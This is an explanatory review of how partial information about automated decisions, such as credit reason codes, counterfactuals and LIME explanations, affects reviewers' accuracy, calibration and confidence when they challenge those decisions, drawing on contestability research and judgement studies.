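# How partial transparency affects reviewers' confidence and accuracy when they challenge automated decisions

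## What is partial transparency, and how is a good challenge measured?

Partial transparency means giving a reviewer some true information about how a model reaches its outputs while the rest stays hidden or is too complex to convey. A reviewer is anyone who judges whether an automated decision is right, and to challenge a particular decision is to dispute or override it. Reviewers usually have to decide whether to object based on a list of inputs, a few reasons or a paragraph of justification. Most research on how well they do this comes from experiments in which people override, correct or predict a model's outputs. Few studies vary the information reviewers get and then score formal appeals.

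Suppose an applicant who earns £30,000 a year asks a bank for a loan, and a model rejects the application. The bank could give the applicant, or the loan officer who handles the complaint, several kinds of true information about the refusal.

### What a reviewer might learn, and what stays hidden

The bank might name the model's inputs. FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit score in the United States, publishes a fact sheet that lists five categories of input and the things the score ignores, such as salary, employer and place of residence. A bare list of inputs leaves out how much each one counts and in which direction. FICO's fact sheet also covers only the score, which lenders combine with other information, often including income. An applicant who reads that the score ignores salary therefore can't conclude that the lender ignored it.

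Weights fill part of that gap. FICO puts payment history at about 35% of the score, the amount owed at 30%, length of credit history at 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types at 10% each. These percentages describe the score in general, but FICO's consumer booklet warns that a category's importance depends on the whole credit report. Credit mix, for example, matters more when the report contains little else. An applicant with little credit history who relies on the published weights will misjudge how much each category mattered.

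Feature disclosure describes the model by giving its inputs and weights. A local explanation describes what drove one output, and the most familiar kind is the list of main reasons that US lenders send to people they refuse. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule on these notices, says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

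A short list of reasons can omit the entry that is wrong. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a numerical example. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One method that a US bank has proposed for picking reasons averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change from an approved applicant's values to this applicant's. Credit history and credit use each change after the other in half of those orders, and only then add the 4, so each averages 2. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists the delinquency and the inquiries, yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4.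 If the record overstated the applicant's credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. The paper also points out a problem with ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone. When either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method gives neither factor any weight.

The reasons also depend on which model the institution happened to pick. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes a defendant whom two models both rate high-risk. The main factor is prior convictions (38%) in one model and age (42%) in the other.

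A different local explanation states the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form, the counterfactual explanation, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. For example, an applicant might be told that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. This leaves out every other route to approval. The change it describes may also involve data that are correct and that the applicant cannot alter, even though other entries could change, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals. Each one also holds everything else fixed. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) observe that someone who raises their income by changing jobs also resets their length of employment, and may still fall short.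 They add that advice about the smallest change can leave an applicant unaware of another feature that counted heavily against them, and that whoever selects the features to highlight gains considerable power over the applicant. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) warns that, because such statements are partial, even a true one about income can hide an unfair bias.

The bank might instead report that its model is right 80% of the time. Li and Steyvers (2025) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that an overall figure doesn't show how reliable an individual prediction is. An applicant who has been refused needs to know how reliable the prediction was in their own case.

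Or a language model might write a rationale saying that the income is modest for the sum requested and that recent inquiries suggest financial strain. This may not reflect how the refusal came about, even though it reads like a reason, and the reader can't tell from the text whether it does. An explanation can also be wrong when the prediction is correct, and the reverse can happen too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes work that treats these as separate cases.

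What any of these disclosures can prove about one decision is a further question. Their practical use depends first on who is reading.

### What the reviewer knows that the model lacks

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) uses "private information" to mean whatever a human decision-maker observes beyond the data available to the algorithm. Reviewers differ in how much private information they have and what it is about.

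The person affected knows the facts of the case at first hand. The applicant can tell whether a debt on the credit report is real, and errors in these reports are common. According to FICO's fact sheet, the three US credit agencies can hold different files on the same person because a lender reports to some agencies and not others, or because a name change left a record incomplete. But the applicant can't see other cases, and so has no way of noticing that the model refuses everyone from the same employer.

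Professionals who can override a model, such as loan officers, university admissions readers and child welfare screeners who take hotline calls, see many cases and often have information from a conversation or document that never reached the model, but this doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes, in its survey of earlier work on professionals, that expert discretion does not always correct errors. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) gives one reason, which is that extra knowledge helps only if it would change the action. A loan officer may know that the applicant's employer is unusually stable, but if the loan would be refused anyway, that knowledge doesn't support a challenge.

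Another kind of reviewer checks an AI system's work, for instance by comparing a drafted report with its sources or confirming labels that a model has assigned. This reviewer may have no private facts and may know less about the subject than the model's training data contain, but knows what the work is for and can look things up. So a result about people checking labels may not apply to people contesting a decision to refuse them something, even if both groups receive the same explanation.

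### Four outcomes and three rates

According to *Knowing What You Know* (2026), the ideal reviewer overrides the model on exactly the items it gets wrong and defers on the rest. Real reviews have four possible outcomes, because the reviewer can override or defer whether the model is right or wrong.

| | Reviewer challenges | Reviewer lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| Decision was wrong | Correct challenge | Missed error |
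| Decision was right | False challenge | Right decision left standing |

Three rates follow from the counts:

- The share of errors caught is correct challenges divided by all wrong decisions.
- The share of right decisions wrongly challenged is false challenges divided by all right decisions.
- The share of challenges that are correct is correct challenges divided by all challenges.

All of this assumes a standard for "wrong", which people dispute in real cases. The refusal might be wrong because an entry in the file is false, because the model discriminates, or because the applicant would have repaid, which the bank will never find out. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the same difficulty for human oversight under the European Union's AI law, where the overseer's task covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. Its hiring example is whether the overseer must accept the system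 provider's idea of fairness. Experiments mostly avoid the problem by using tasks with known answers.

The following figures are invented to show how the rates behave. A reviewer checks 100 decisions, 20 of which are wrong, first without information about the model and then with partial information.

| Invented example | No information | Partial information |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 25 | 40 |
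| Correct challenges | 10 | 12 |
| False challenges | 15 | 28 |
| Missed errors | 10 | 8 |
| Right decisions left standing | 65 | 52 |
| Errors caught | 50% | 60% |
| Right decisions wrongly challenged | 19% | 35% |
| Challenges that are correct | 40% | 30% |
| Average confidence that a challenge is right | 60% | 75% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 20 points | 45 points |

The disclosure led to two more correct challenges and thirteen more false ones. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than six and a half times as much harm as a false challenge, which might well be true for a wrongly refused mortgage but probably isn't for a mislabelled photograph. Reporting only the share of errors caught would make the disclosure look like a success, because that measure leaves out the false challenges.

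Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two things that changed here. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. Write H for the share of errors caught, F for the share of right decisions wrongly challenged, and Φ⁻¹ for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

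- Sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones, is d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F).
- The criterion, how much evidence the reviewer demands before challenging, is c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)].

In the invented example, d′ falls from 0.89 to 0.64 and c falls from 0.44 to 0.07. The reviewer became much more willing to object and somewhat worse at telling which decisions deserved an objection. The reviewer caught more errors only because the threshold for objecting was lower. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI assistance routinely miss such shifts because they measure accuracy and agreement with the AI.

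A lower threshold for challenging decisions is not in itself a fault, because the best threshold depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. If 80 of every 100 decisions are right and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, then under the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the reviewer should challenge only when the evidence is at least four times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one. If missing a wrong decision is four times as serious as challenging a right one, any evidence that points towards an error is enough.

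The share of challenges that are correct needs particular care because it changes with the quality of the model, even when the reviewer stays the same. If the uninformed reviewer had a better model, wrong in only 5 cases of 100, and still challenged 50% of its wrong decisions and 19% of its correct ones, only about 12% of the challenges would be correct. An appeals office might wrongly conclude from this lower share that its reviewers had got worse.

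### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that prove correct. A reviewer who is 60% sure of each challenge but right in only 40% of them is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgements from their incorrect ones. It differs from d′, which concerns the decisions under review rather than the reviewer's judgements about them. Li and Steyvers, who study the confidence scores of AI systems, measure metacognitive sensitivity as the probability that a randomly chosen correct judgement carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish correct judgements from incorrect ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Psychologists apply the same idea to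 people.

Confidence ratings can separate correct answers from incorrect ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every incorrect one. Ratings can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the good challenges, as when a reviewer who is right in 40% of challenges states 40% confidence in each of them.

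The invented example specifies the reviewer's calibration but not their sensitivity. If the informed reviewer states 75% confidence for all 40 challenges, nobody can use those ratings to tell the correct challenges from the false ones. If the reviewer instead states 96% for the 12 correct challenges and 66% for the 28 false ones, the average is still 75% and the gap still 45 points, but an office that looked first at everything above 90% would find only real errors. An applicant deciding whether an appeal is worth the fee needs calibrated confidence, because the decision depends on the number itself, while an office that ranks appeals needs sensitivity. Calibration is also easier to repair. Li and Steyvers note that developers can often rescale an AI system's confidence afterward, while improving sensitivity typically requires changes to the system's design or training.

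Metacognitive sensitivity is hard to compare between groups because people who are better at the task have more information on which to base their confidence. An experienced loan officer may show higher sensitivity than a novice merely through knowing more about loans. Servajean and Servajean recommend a measure called meta-d′, which expresses the quality of the confidence ratings on the same scale as d′, so dividing meta-d′ by d′ shows how much of the available information the person used. This correction matters for disclosure because information about a model may change both a reviewer's skill at the task and their insight into that skill, and a raw sensitivity score mixes the two.

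*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people judged answers from a language model. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers but did not improve their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The experiments measured confidence in the AI's answers, which is different from a reviewer's confidence in a challenge.

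### Trust, confidence and agreement

Trust in the model is an attitude towards the system, while confidence is a belief about one's own judgement. Agreement with the model is a behaviour, measured as the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the model's. High agreement does not necessarily show trust or confidence. A loan officer may distrust the model and feel unsure about the applicant, but still let the refusal stand because overriding it means an hour of paperwork.

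*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports early experiments on apartment prices that measured confidence and reliance separately. Participants rated, on separate five-point scales, their confidence in their guess at the model's output, in the model's prediction, and in their own price estimate. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a simple model with its workings visible were a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions than those who saw a larger model as a black box, but their own estimates were no closer to the model's. The difference in confidence was small and did not recur in the second experiment, but a study that measured only trust would have reported an effect on reliance that wasn't there.

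People's self-confidence can also affect how often they agree with a model, even when the model's quality stays the same. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken.

How often a reviewer agrees with the model doesn't measure whether the reviewer is right. The informed reviewer in the invented example agrees with the model in 60 of 100 cases, but a reviewer who made 40 challenges and caught all 20 errors would have the same agreement rate. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, usually alongside better measures. Other studies, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), report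 only whether the person and AI together do better than the person alone. Joint accuracy does reveal a problem in the invented example, where it falls from 75% to 64%, but a reviewer who never challenged anything would score 80% without catching any errors.

Overreliance has two definitions. The broad one is following a model's output when it is wrong, which includes every missed error. Many recent experiments use a narrower one: they record the participant's own answer before showing the AI's advice, and count overreliance only when the participant switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses the narrower definition, points out that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer already matches the advice. The two-step design isolates the influence of the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used it. Only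 the broad definition applies to appeals, because applicants do not record their own answer before they see the decision.

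## What can a partial explanation prove about a single decision?

An applicant who spots something odd in the explanation of a refusal has not yet shown that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examine common kinds of explanation in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They conclude that, even when the applicant's intuitions are sound, an odd explanation proves at most that the model makes a mistake about this applicant or a similar one.

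Most technical work on explanations has aimed at recourse rather than at helping people contest a decision. Recourse means telling people what to change about themselves to get a better decision next time. *The Perils of Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) gives the example of a refused applicant who learns that full-time work would have secured the loan, and who could therefore change jobs and reapply. Recourse assumes that the refusal was correct, whereas someone who contests it maintains that they would have repaid the loan as they are, and wants the bank to change the decision it has already made.

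### Three standards for the same decision

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions about an applicant i, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

- The normatively correct decision is d*(i) = y(i), where y(i) is 1 if the applicant would in fact repay and 0 if not.
- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x stands for the applicant's true features, p(x) for the true probability that someone with those features repays, and τ for the threshold the bank has chosen.
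- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise, where x̃ stands for the features in the bank's records and p̂ for the model's estimate of the probability.

"Normatively" refers to the bank's own aim of lending to people who will repay, whether or not that aim is good. Suppose the bank requires a repayment probability of at least 0.8. The model estimates 0.7 for an applicant whose true probability is 0.9, so the bank refuses. That refusal is epistemically wrong, but it is normatively correct if the applicant would have lost their job and defaulted. A refusal can also be epistemically correct but normatively wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine an applicant for whom all the evidence points to default, but who would later win the lottery and repay.

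They then define four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for overturning a decision to the weakest:

| Level | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match how things really are with the applicant: d̂(x̃) ≠ d*(i) |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what the applicant's true features warrant: d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly at some point within a small distance ε of the applicant's record |
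| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off at some point within that distance |

When the recorded data are right, each of the lower three levels implies any level below it. If the applicant's own refusal is epistemically wrong, there is a wrong decision in the neighbourhood, and if any decision is epistemically wrong, the probability behind it must be wrong too. The lower levels don't imply the higher ones. Almost every model is inaccurate somewhere, so the weaker findings provide little evidence about one person's decision.

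### From an odd explanation to an error nearby

For their loan case, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German Credit dataset of 1,000 borrowers. They looked for the smallest change to a single input that would flip each refusal, then picked the most striking result. The tree refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382.

Most people would think that an extra 38 shouldn't change the decision, and certainly shouldn't improve it. If they are right, the two requests deserve the same answer, and the model is wrong about one of them. If both deserve approval, the model was wrong to refuse the actual request. If neither does, the refusal was right, and the model would have been wrong to approve the hypothetical request. The counterfactual is the same in both cases, so the applicant can't use it to tell whether the refusal was wrong.

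A toy example shows that the unhelpful case is a real possibility. A single feature runs from 0 to 1, the true probability of repayment equals the feature, and the threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate climbs twice as fast as it should, reaches 1 at the midpoint and then falls back to 0, so the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.2, correctly, and would approve the same applicant at 0.26, incorrectly. (Freiesleben and colleagues put the flip at 0.25, where the estimate is exactly 0.5 and the model still refuses, but 0.26 makes their point.)

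LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) supports an even weaker conclusion. It generates many variations on the applicant's record, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs. In the loan case, the requested amount had a weight of +0.0614, which suggests that a larger request raises the chance of approval. Suppose that, other things being equal, the true chance of repayment never rises with the amount. If the model's probabilities were correct for all records close to the applicant's, they would fall or stay level as the amount rose. If LIME also varied the inputs independently, the mean squared error of a formula with a rising term for the amount would be at least the variance of that term. So if the error is smaller than that, the model's probability must be wrong for some record close to the applicant's.

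But a model can get a probability wrong and still make the right decision. In the toy example, the model estimates a probability of 0.8 for an applicant at 0.6, and its estimates near that point fall when they should rise. It still correctly approves that applicant and everyone within 0.1 of them.

Anchors are sets of conditions under which a model nearly always gives similar cases the same output. For example, a simpler decision tree trained on the same data refused all 83 training cases that combined certain checking-account codes with a loan of more than 31 months. Freiesleben and colleagues contrast this with a rule that applicants with such long loans should be accepted if their savings are high enough. Ten training cases met both the anchor's conditions and the rule's, so if the rule is sound, the tree was wrong to refuse those ten. The rule doesn't cover applicants with low savings,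 so this conflict doesn't help them challenge a refusal.

An applicant with high savings has a stronger case than the argument allows. If the rule really gives sufficient grounds for approval, refusing someone who meets it is epistemically wrong, and the applicant can show this without the anchor. The counterexample from Freiesleben and colleagues involves a person whom the rule doesn't cover. Their result is therefore best read as a limit on what the explanation contributes, since a strong enough intuition could settle the case alone. Such intuitions are hard to find, though. Large debts, for example, can outweigh the very high salary that many people assume is sufficient for credit.

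### Evidence about the applicant's own case

Suppose the applicant in the loan case had really asked for 1,382 and a clerk had typed 1,344. The model's two outputs are the same as before, but now they are enough to overturn the refusal, because the bank's own model approves the correct record. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, three kinds of evidence can warrant reversal, and this is the simplest. The applicant has to prove that an entry is wrong and show that correcting it changes the decision. To do this, the applicant needs to see the data and be able to run the model on other inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law may already give people a right to both. The proof assumes that the model decides correctly when its data are right, which the bank could dispute only by casting doubt on the model it uses.

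People can also challenge a decision with evidence that the model did not use. For example, a student accused of cheating can produce drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. This evidence can overrule the accusation even if it was reasonable given what the detection system measured. Formally, extra features E overrule a decision when the correct decision given both E and the original features X differs from the correct decision given X alone. Institutions rarely have a model that can take arbitrary new evidence into account, so the student must argue that the evidence changes the probability of cheating enough to reverse the decision, and the matter often ends in negotiation.

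Freiesleben and colleagues support the duty to consider such evidence with a theorem that ideal decisions using the extra features are, on average, normatively wrong no more often than ideal decisions without them. Their proof works only for a threshold of one half. With a higher threshold, a lender might approve only applicants whose chance of repayment is above 90%. If the recorded features of 100 applicants all give a 94% chance, the lender approves everyone, and 6 default. New evidence then shows that 50 of them have a 100% chance and 50 have an 88% chance. The lender now refuses the second group, of whom 44 would have repaid, so wrong decisions rise from 6 to 44. A 90% threshold is reasonable if a default costs the lender nine times as much as a lost customer, and on that scale the cost of mistakes falls from 54 to 44. The extra evidence therefore improves decisions by the lender's standards,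 which may differ from what applicants want.

The whole framework holds institutions to their own norms. An applicant can't use it to object that the bank's threshold is too strict, nor can a student use it to object that the school shouldn't punish AI use at all. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on these ethical grounds, but leave such challenges to other work.

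The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Some of the choices developers make when they train a model are arbitrary, such as the random seed, and different choices give models that have similar overall accuracy but disagree about some individuals. Suppose a bank could have ended up with any of 100 such models, of which 60 refuse the applicant and 40 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong, so a model drawn at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general, the chance is at least the share of models in the minority.

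That share never exceeds one half, so the bound can't show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. The bound also doesn't depend on which side the bank's own model is on. Among 100 models, it is 10% whether the bank's model is one of 90 that refuse or one of 10 that refuse. The applicant whom 90 models would approve seems to have the better case, but making it requires also assuming that the majority is usually right, and models trained on the same data can share mistakes.

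How many people receive conflicting predictions depends on which models count as equally good. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, enumerated more than two million simple decision trees with similar performance on US reoffending data and found that the trees disagreed about 52% of people. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied people released from Catalan prisons. They allowed a smaller difference in performance between models and also required the models to meet fairness and consistency criteria. Their 78 models disagreed about roughly 30% of people, most of whom were close to the threshold, and the models largely made the same errors. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports earlier work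 in which such disagreement disproportionately affected minority groups.

Reversing a decision because models disagree therefore requires a further rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt. For prisons, where the law traditionally resolves doubt in favour of the accused, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the good models produces. They call this a built-in appeal. Among people released in 2019, it wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for single models of a similar type. It also missed 31% of those who did reoffend, up from 17%. Banks have no similar tradition of resolving doubt in the applicant's favour. Frohnapfel and colleagues, who include Meding, recommend only that a human look at cases where models conflict, which seems to be all that the bound supports on its own.

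### Grounds for a second look

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that an institution revoke a decision. They include demands for a review, a correction or a rerun. Their definition sets a lower standard than overturning a decision would require, because the evidence only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

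By this standard, a single counterfactual is sometimes enough. If a model would have offered a rejected applicant an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, Huang and Grote think the applicant can demand revocation even if race was not the main reason for the rejection. The complaint doesn't depend on whether the applicant would have been good at the job, because even an epistemically correct decision can break a rule about which features may count. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside this kind of ground, but Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) treat such rules as central, and describe contesting as assessing whether a decision and its explanation are permissible under an organisation's governance framework. *Counterfactuals Without Worlds* argues that an altered record which flips the output is evidence about the model. To support a contest, the counterfactual must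 also show what could have been different about the person and why that would have mattered.

Most counterfactuals need other facts to support a complaint. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for service jobs with employers whose screening software used personality tests. Behm's complaint depended on the counterfactual that better test scores would have led to an interview. It also required evidence that the illness had lowered the scores and had little bearing on the work. Behm had earlier job reports as evidence, but another candidate with the same scores and the same counterfactual might not.

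Huang and Grote also imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. Yaojun learns that the rating would have been lower for a non-vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with that condition tend to have too much iron. Freiesleben and colleagues would call the diagnosis overruling evidence. The counterfactual can show Yaojun that the diagnosis is worth mentioning, if Yaojun knows enough medicine to make the connection.

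Counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong data. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high. A counterfactual exposes the error only if it happens to name a ratio that would have qualified her and she can calculate that her real ratio is already lower. Showing her the record would be a simpler way to reveal the error.

It's also hard to give people the counterfactual they need. Counterfactuals that help someone contest a decision tend to involve features the person can't change, such as race or age, while recourse needs features they can change. One statement will rarely serve both purposes. Combinations matter too, since a model might reject an applicant when only their race is changed to white or only their sex to male, but accept them when both are changed. Five such yes-or-no features have 31 combinations to check.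 If the institution chooses which counterfactuals to show, it can leave out the damaging ones, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* finds that an outside auditor may struggle to detect this even with full access to the explanation procedure. Huang and Grote therefore want people to run a limited number of their own queries, with a case worker's help.

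Both papers ask for this kind of access, but they picture the dispute differently. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that the bank wants to lend to everyone who will repay and will yield to good evidence, though they acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial. Huang and Grote assume a conflict from the start, because an institution may prefer that nobody finds its errors. Even a weak ground for a challenge can then be valuable if it obliges the institution to answer. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) describes a 58-year-old job applicant whose score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, past the 0.60 cut-off, when she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011. Under Stewart's proposal, the employer would have to justify the difference on appeal, though the difference wouldn't itself reverse the rejection.

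The tree in the loan case was right 68% of the time on the data held back for testing and refused 26.4% of the good risks. With 200 test cases, 140 of them good risks, those rates imply 70 refusals, of which 37 went to people who were good risks. Anyone refused by this tree had reason to ask for a second look before seeing an explanation. (It is a deliberately overgrown tree, and approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time.)

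An odd explanation is evidence of an error only if such explanations accompany wrong decisions more often than right ones. Neither Freiesleben and colleagues nor Huang and Grote measure whether they do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of a bank's 100 refusals are wrong, and that asking for a larger loan appears to improve the applicant's chances in 12 of those 20 cases and in 24 of the 80 correct refusals. A reviewer who challenges all 36 will be right in 12 of them, so the odd explanation raises the chance of an error from 20% to 33%. That may well justify a review. But a reviewer who feels 90% sure of each challenge, reasoning that no sound model would favour larger loans, is overconfident by 57 percentage points. If the reviewer is right about larger loans, the model does err on applications similar to each of the 36, but that doesn't justify equal confidence that it was wrong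 to refuse the applicant.

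## Does partial information make reviewers more confident, and why?

People often become more confident in a judgement as they learn more, even when the judgement doesn't improve. Psychologists measured this effect decades before people began reviewing algorithms' decisions. Experiments on AI have since found it in some tasks but not others. Part of the rise in confidence comes from seeing the model's answer, whatever explanation goes with it.

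### Judgement research before AI

The classic study is Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). Oskamp gave 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists and most of the others psychology students, a real man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 questions about the man's behaviour and attitudes and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored about 20%.

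| What the judges had read | Average accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A brief description | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| Also his childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| Also his school and college years | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Also his army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% |

Accuracy hardly moved, while the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 7 points to 25. The judges also changed fewer answers as the file grew, which suggests that they were fitting new material to a view they had already formed. Some of the rise in confidence may have come from answering the same questions four times.

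The extra pages didn't help Oskamp's judges, but in *The Illusion of Knowledge* (2007), Crystal Hall, Lynn Ariss and Alexander Todorov found a case in which true information made predictions less accurate. They asked basketball fans to predict the winners of professional games. Everyone saw the teams' win records and the half-time score, and half also learned the teams' names. The fans who knew the names were more confident but less accurate, because they gave the statistics less weight and tended to back familiar teams against the odds. When they bet real money, they earned less than the others but still believed the names had helped.

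In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied a different kind of confidence, the sense of knowing how something works. They asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants rated their understanding lower after writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, procedures and stories, and strongest for devices whose working parts people can see. A reviewer who has seen a few of a model's inputs and weights may overestimate their understanding in a similar way, because they can see some of the parts but don't have to explain how those parts produce the result.

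In *The Illusion of Information Adequacy* (2024), Hunter Gehlbach, Carly Robinson and Angus Fletcher tested whether people notice that information is missing. Their 1,261 participants read about a school with a failing water supply and recommended whether it should merge with another school. Some read the arguments on both sides, while others read only those for merging or only those against. People who read one side rated their information roughly as adequate as the fully informed group rated theirs, and felt just as competent to decide. Their recommendations followed the side they had read. Some of them later read the other side, and their recommendations came to resemble those of the fully informed group. So they had been willing to change their minds, but hadn't suspected there was more to read.

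None of these studies involved a model, and three of them concern facts about the case or the question. A disclosure mostly adds facts about the model, which people could treat with more or less caution than facts about the case or the question.

### Explanations of AI outputs

An explanation that gives people a real understanding of a model should help them predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 volunteers and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The volunteers read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which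 could easily be chance.

The gains depended on how the second question differed from the first. When it only added background facts, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When it reversed an assumption, as in asking whether a president would have visited Berlin if France had no king, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still worse than a coin toss. The volunteers' comments show why. One read that a school lunch programme covers only eligible pupils and correctly applied that condition to the new question. Another read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth call this second kind of explanation persuasive but not diagnostic. They still conclude that explanations help people anticipate a model's behaviour, which is generous given how small the gains were. Because the explanation always came in the second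 phase, some of the rise in confidence may also have come from attempting the task a second time.

Hong and Roth also ran the test with language models in place of people. Explanations produced average gains of about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the items that people had also judged, the model's predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time, which is low for yes-or-no questions. Using simulated reviewers would have greatly overstated how much these explanations help people.

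Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied how people decide whether a model is right, which is a different task from predicting its output. Like Oskamp, they revealed information in stages. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which one of eight images completes a pattern. The students answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing an AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model from Anthropic, or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected a smaller network's output. Accuracy was 37.0% unaided, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, while confidence rose.

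Cohen and colleagues stopped each block of puzzles after four disagreements between the student and the AI, and analysed 206 trials that began with such a disagreement. These trials resemble reviews because the student had to either keep their answer or give it up. When the AI was wrong, the students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. So explanations didn't help when students disagreed with the AI, which is when help mattered most, though with so few students the study could have missed a modest benefit.

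Students were much more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they were less confident in their own. Those with the lowest confidence in their first answer switched 81.8% of the time, and those with the highest confidence switched 35.9% of the time. This pattern remained after Cohen and colleagues accounted for whether the student and the AI were right. Anything that raises reviewers' confidence before they see a decision could therefore lead them to challenge more decisions, both correct and incorrect ones.

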